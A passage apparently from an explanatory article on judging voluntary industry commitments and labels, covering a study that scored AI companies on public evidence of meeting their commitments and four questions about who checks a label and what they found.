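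A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company by the end of 2024. The company may still have protected its models, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the 11 rarely develop their own models, so the promise hardly suited them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, but they are large companies that may publish more anyway.

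The study has no baseline from before the commitments and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The researchers recommend that signatories report within six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitments led them to change anything. A company could make that report more useful by recording its practices on the day it signs.

### Four questions to ask about a label

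A buyer, journalist or official faced with a label can work through the following questions.

1. **What does it cover?** Read the certificate's scope, then name the harm that worries you and see whether the standard behind the label mentions it.
2. **Who paid the checker?** If the company did, find out whether it can switch to a more lenient one next year. Ask whether the checker arrived unannounced and spoke to people who might have suffered harm. Most schemes that MSI Integrity reviewed did not require any unannounced audits. If nobody checked, give the label the same weight as the company's advertising.
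3. **What did the checker find?** Look for a published report that names faults and deadlines for fixing them. Only half of the schemes that monitor their members put such reports online, according to MSI Integrity. Prefer counts of injuries or emissions to counts of policies, and ask how non-members did over the same period.
4. **Whom has the scheme removed, and why?** Of 18 schemes with the power to discipline members, 11 published the names of those they had suspended or expelled. Ignore removals for unpaid fees, and give members no credit for an empty list unless inspections were frequent.
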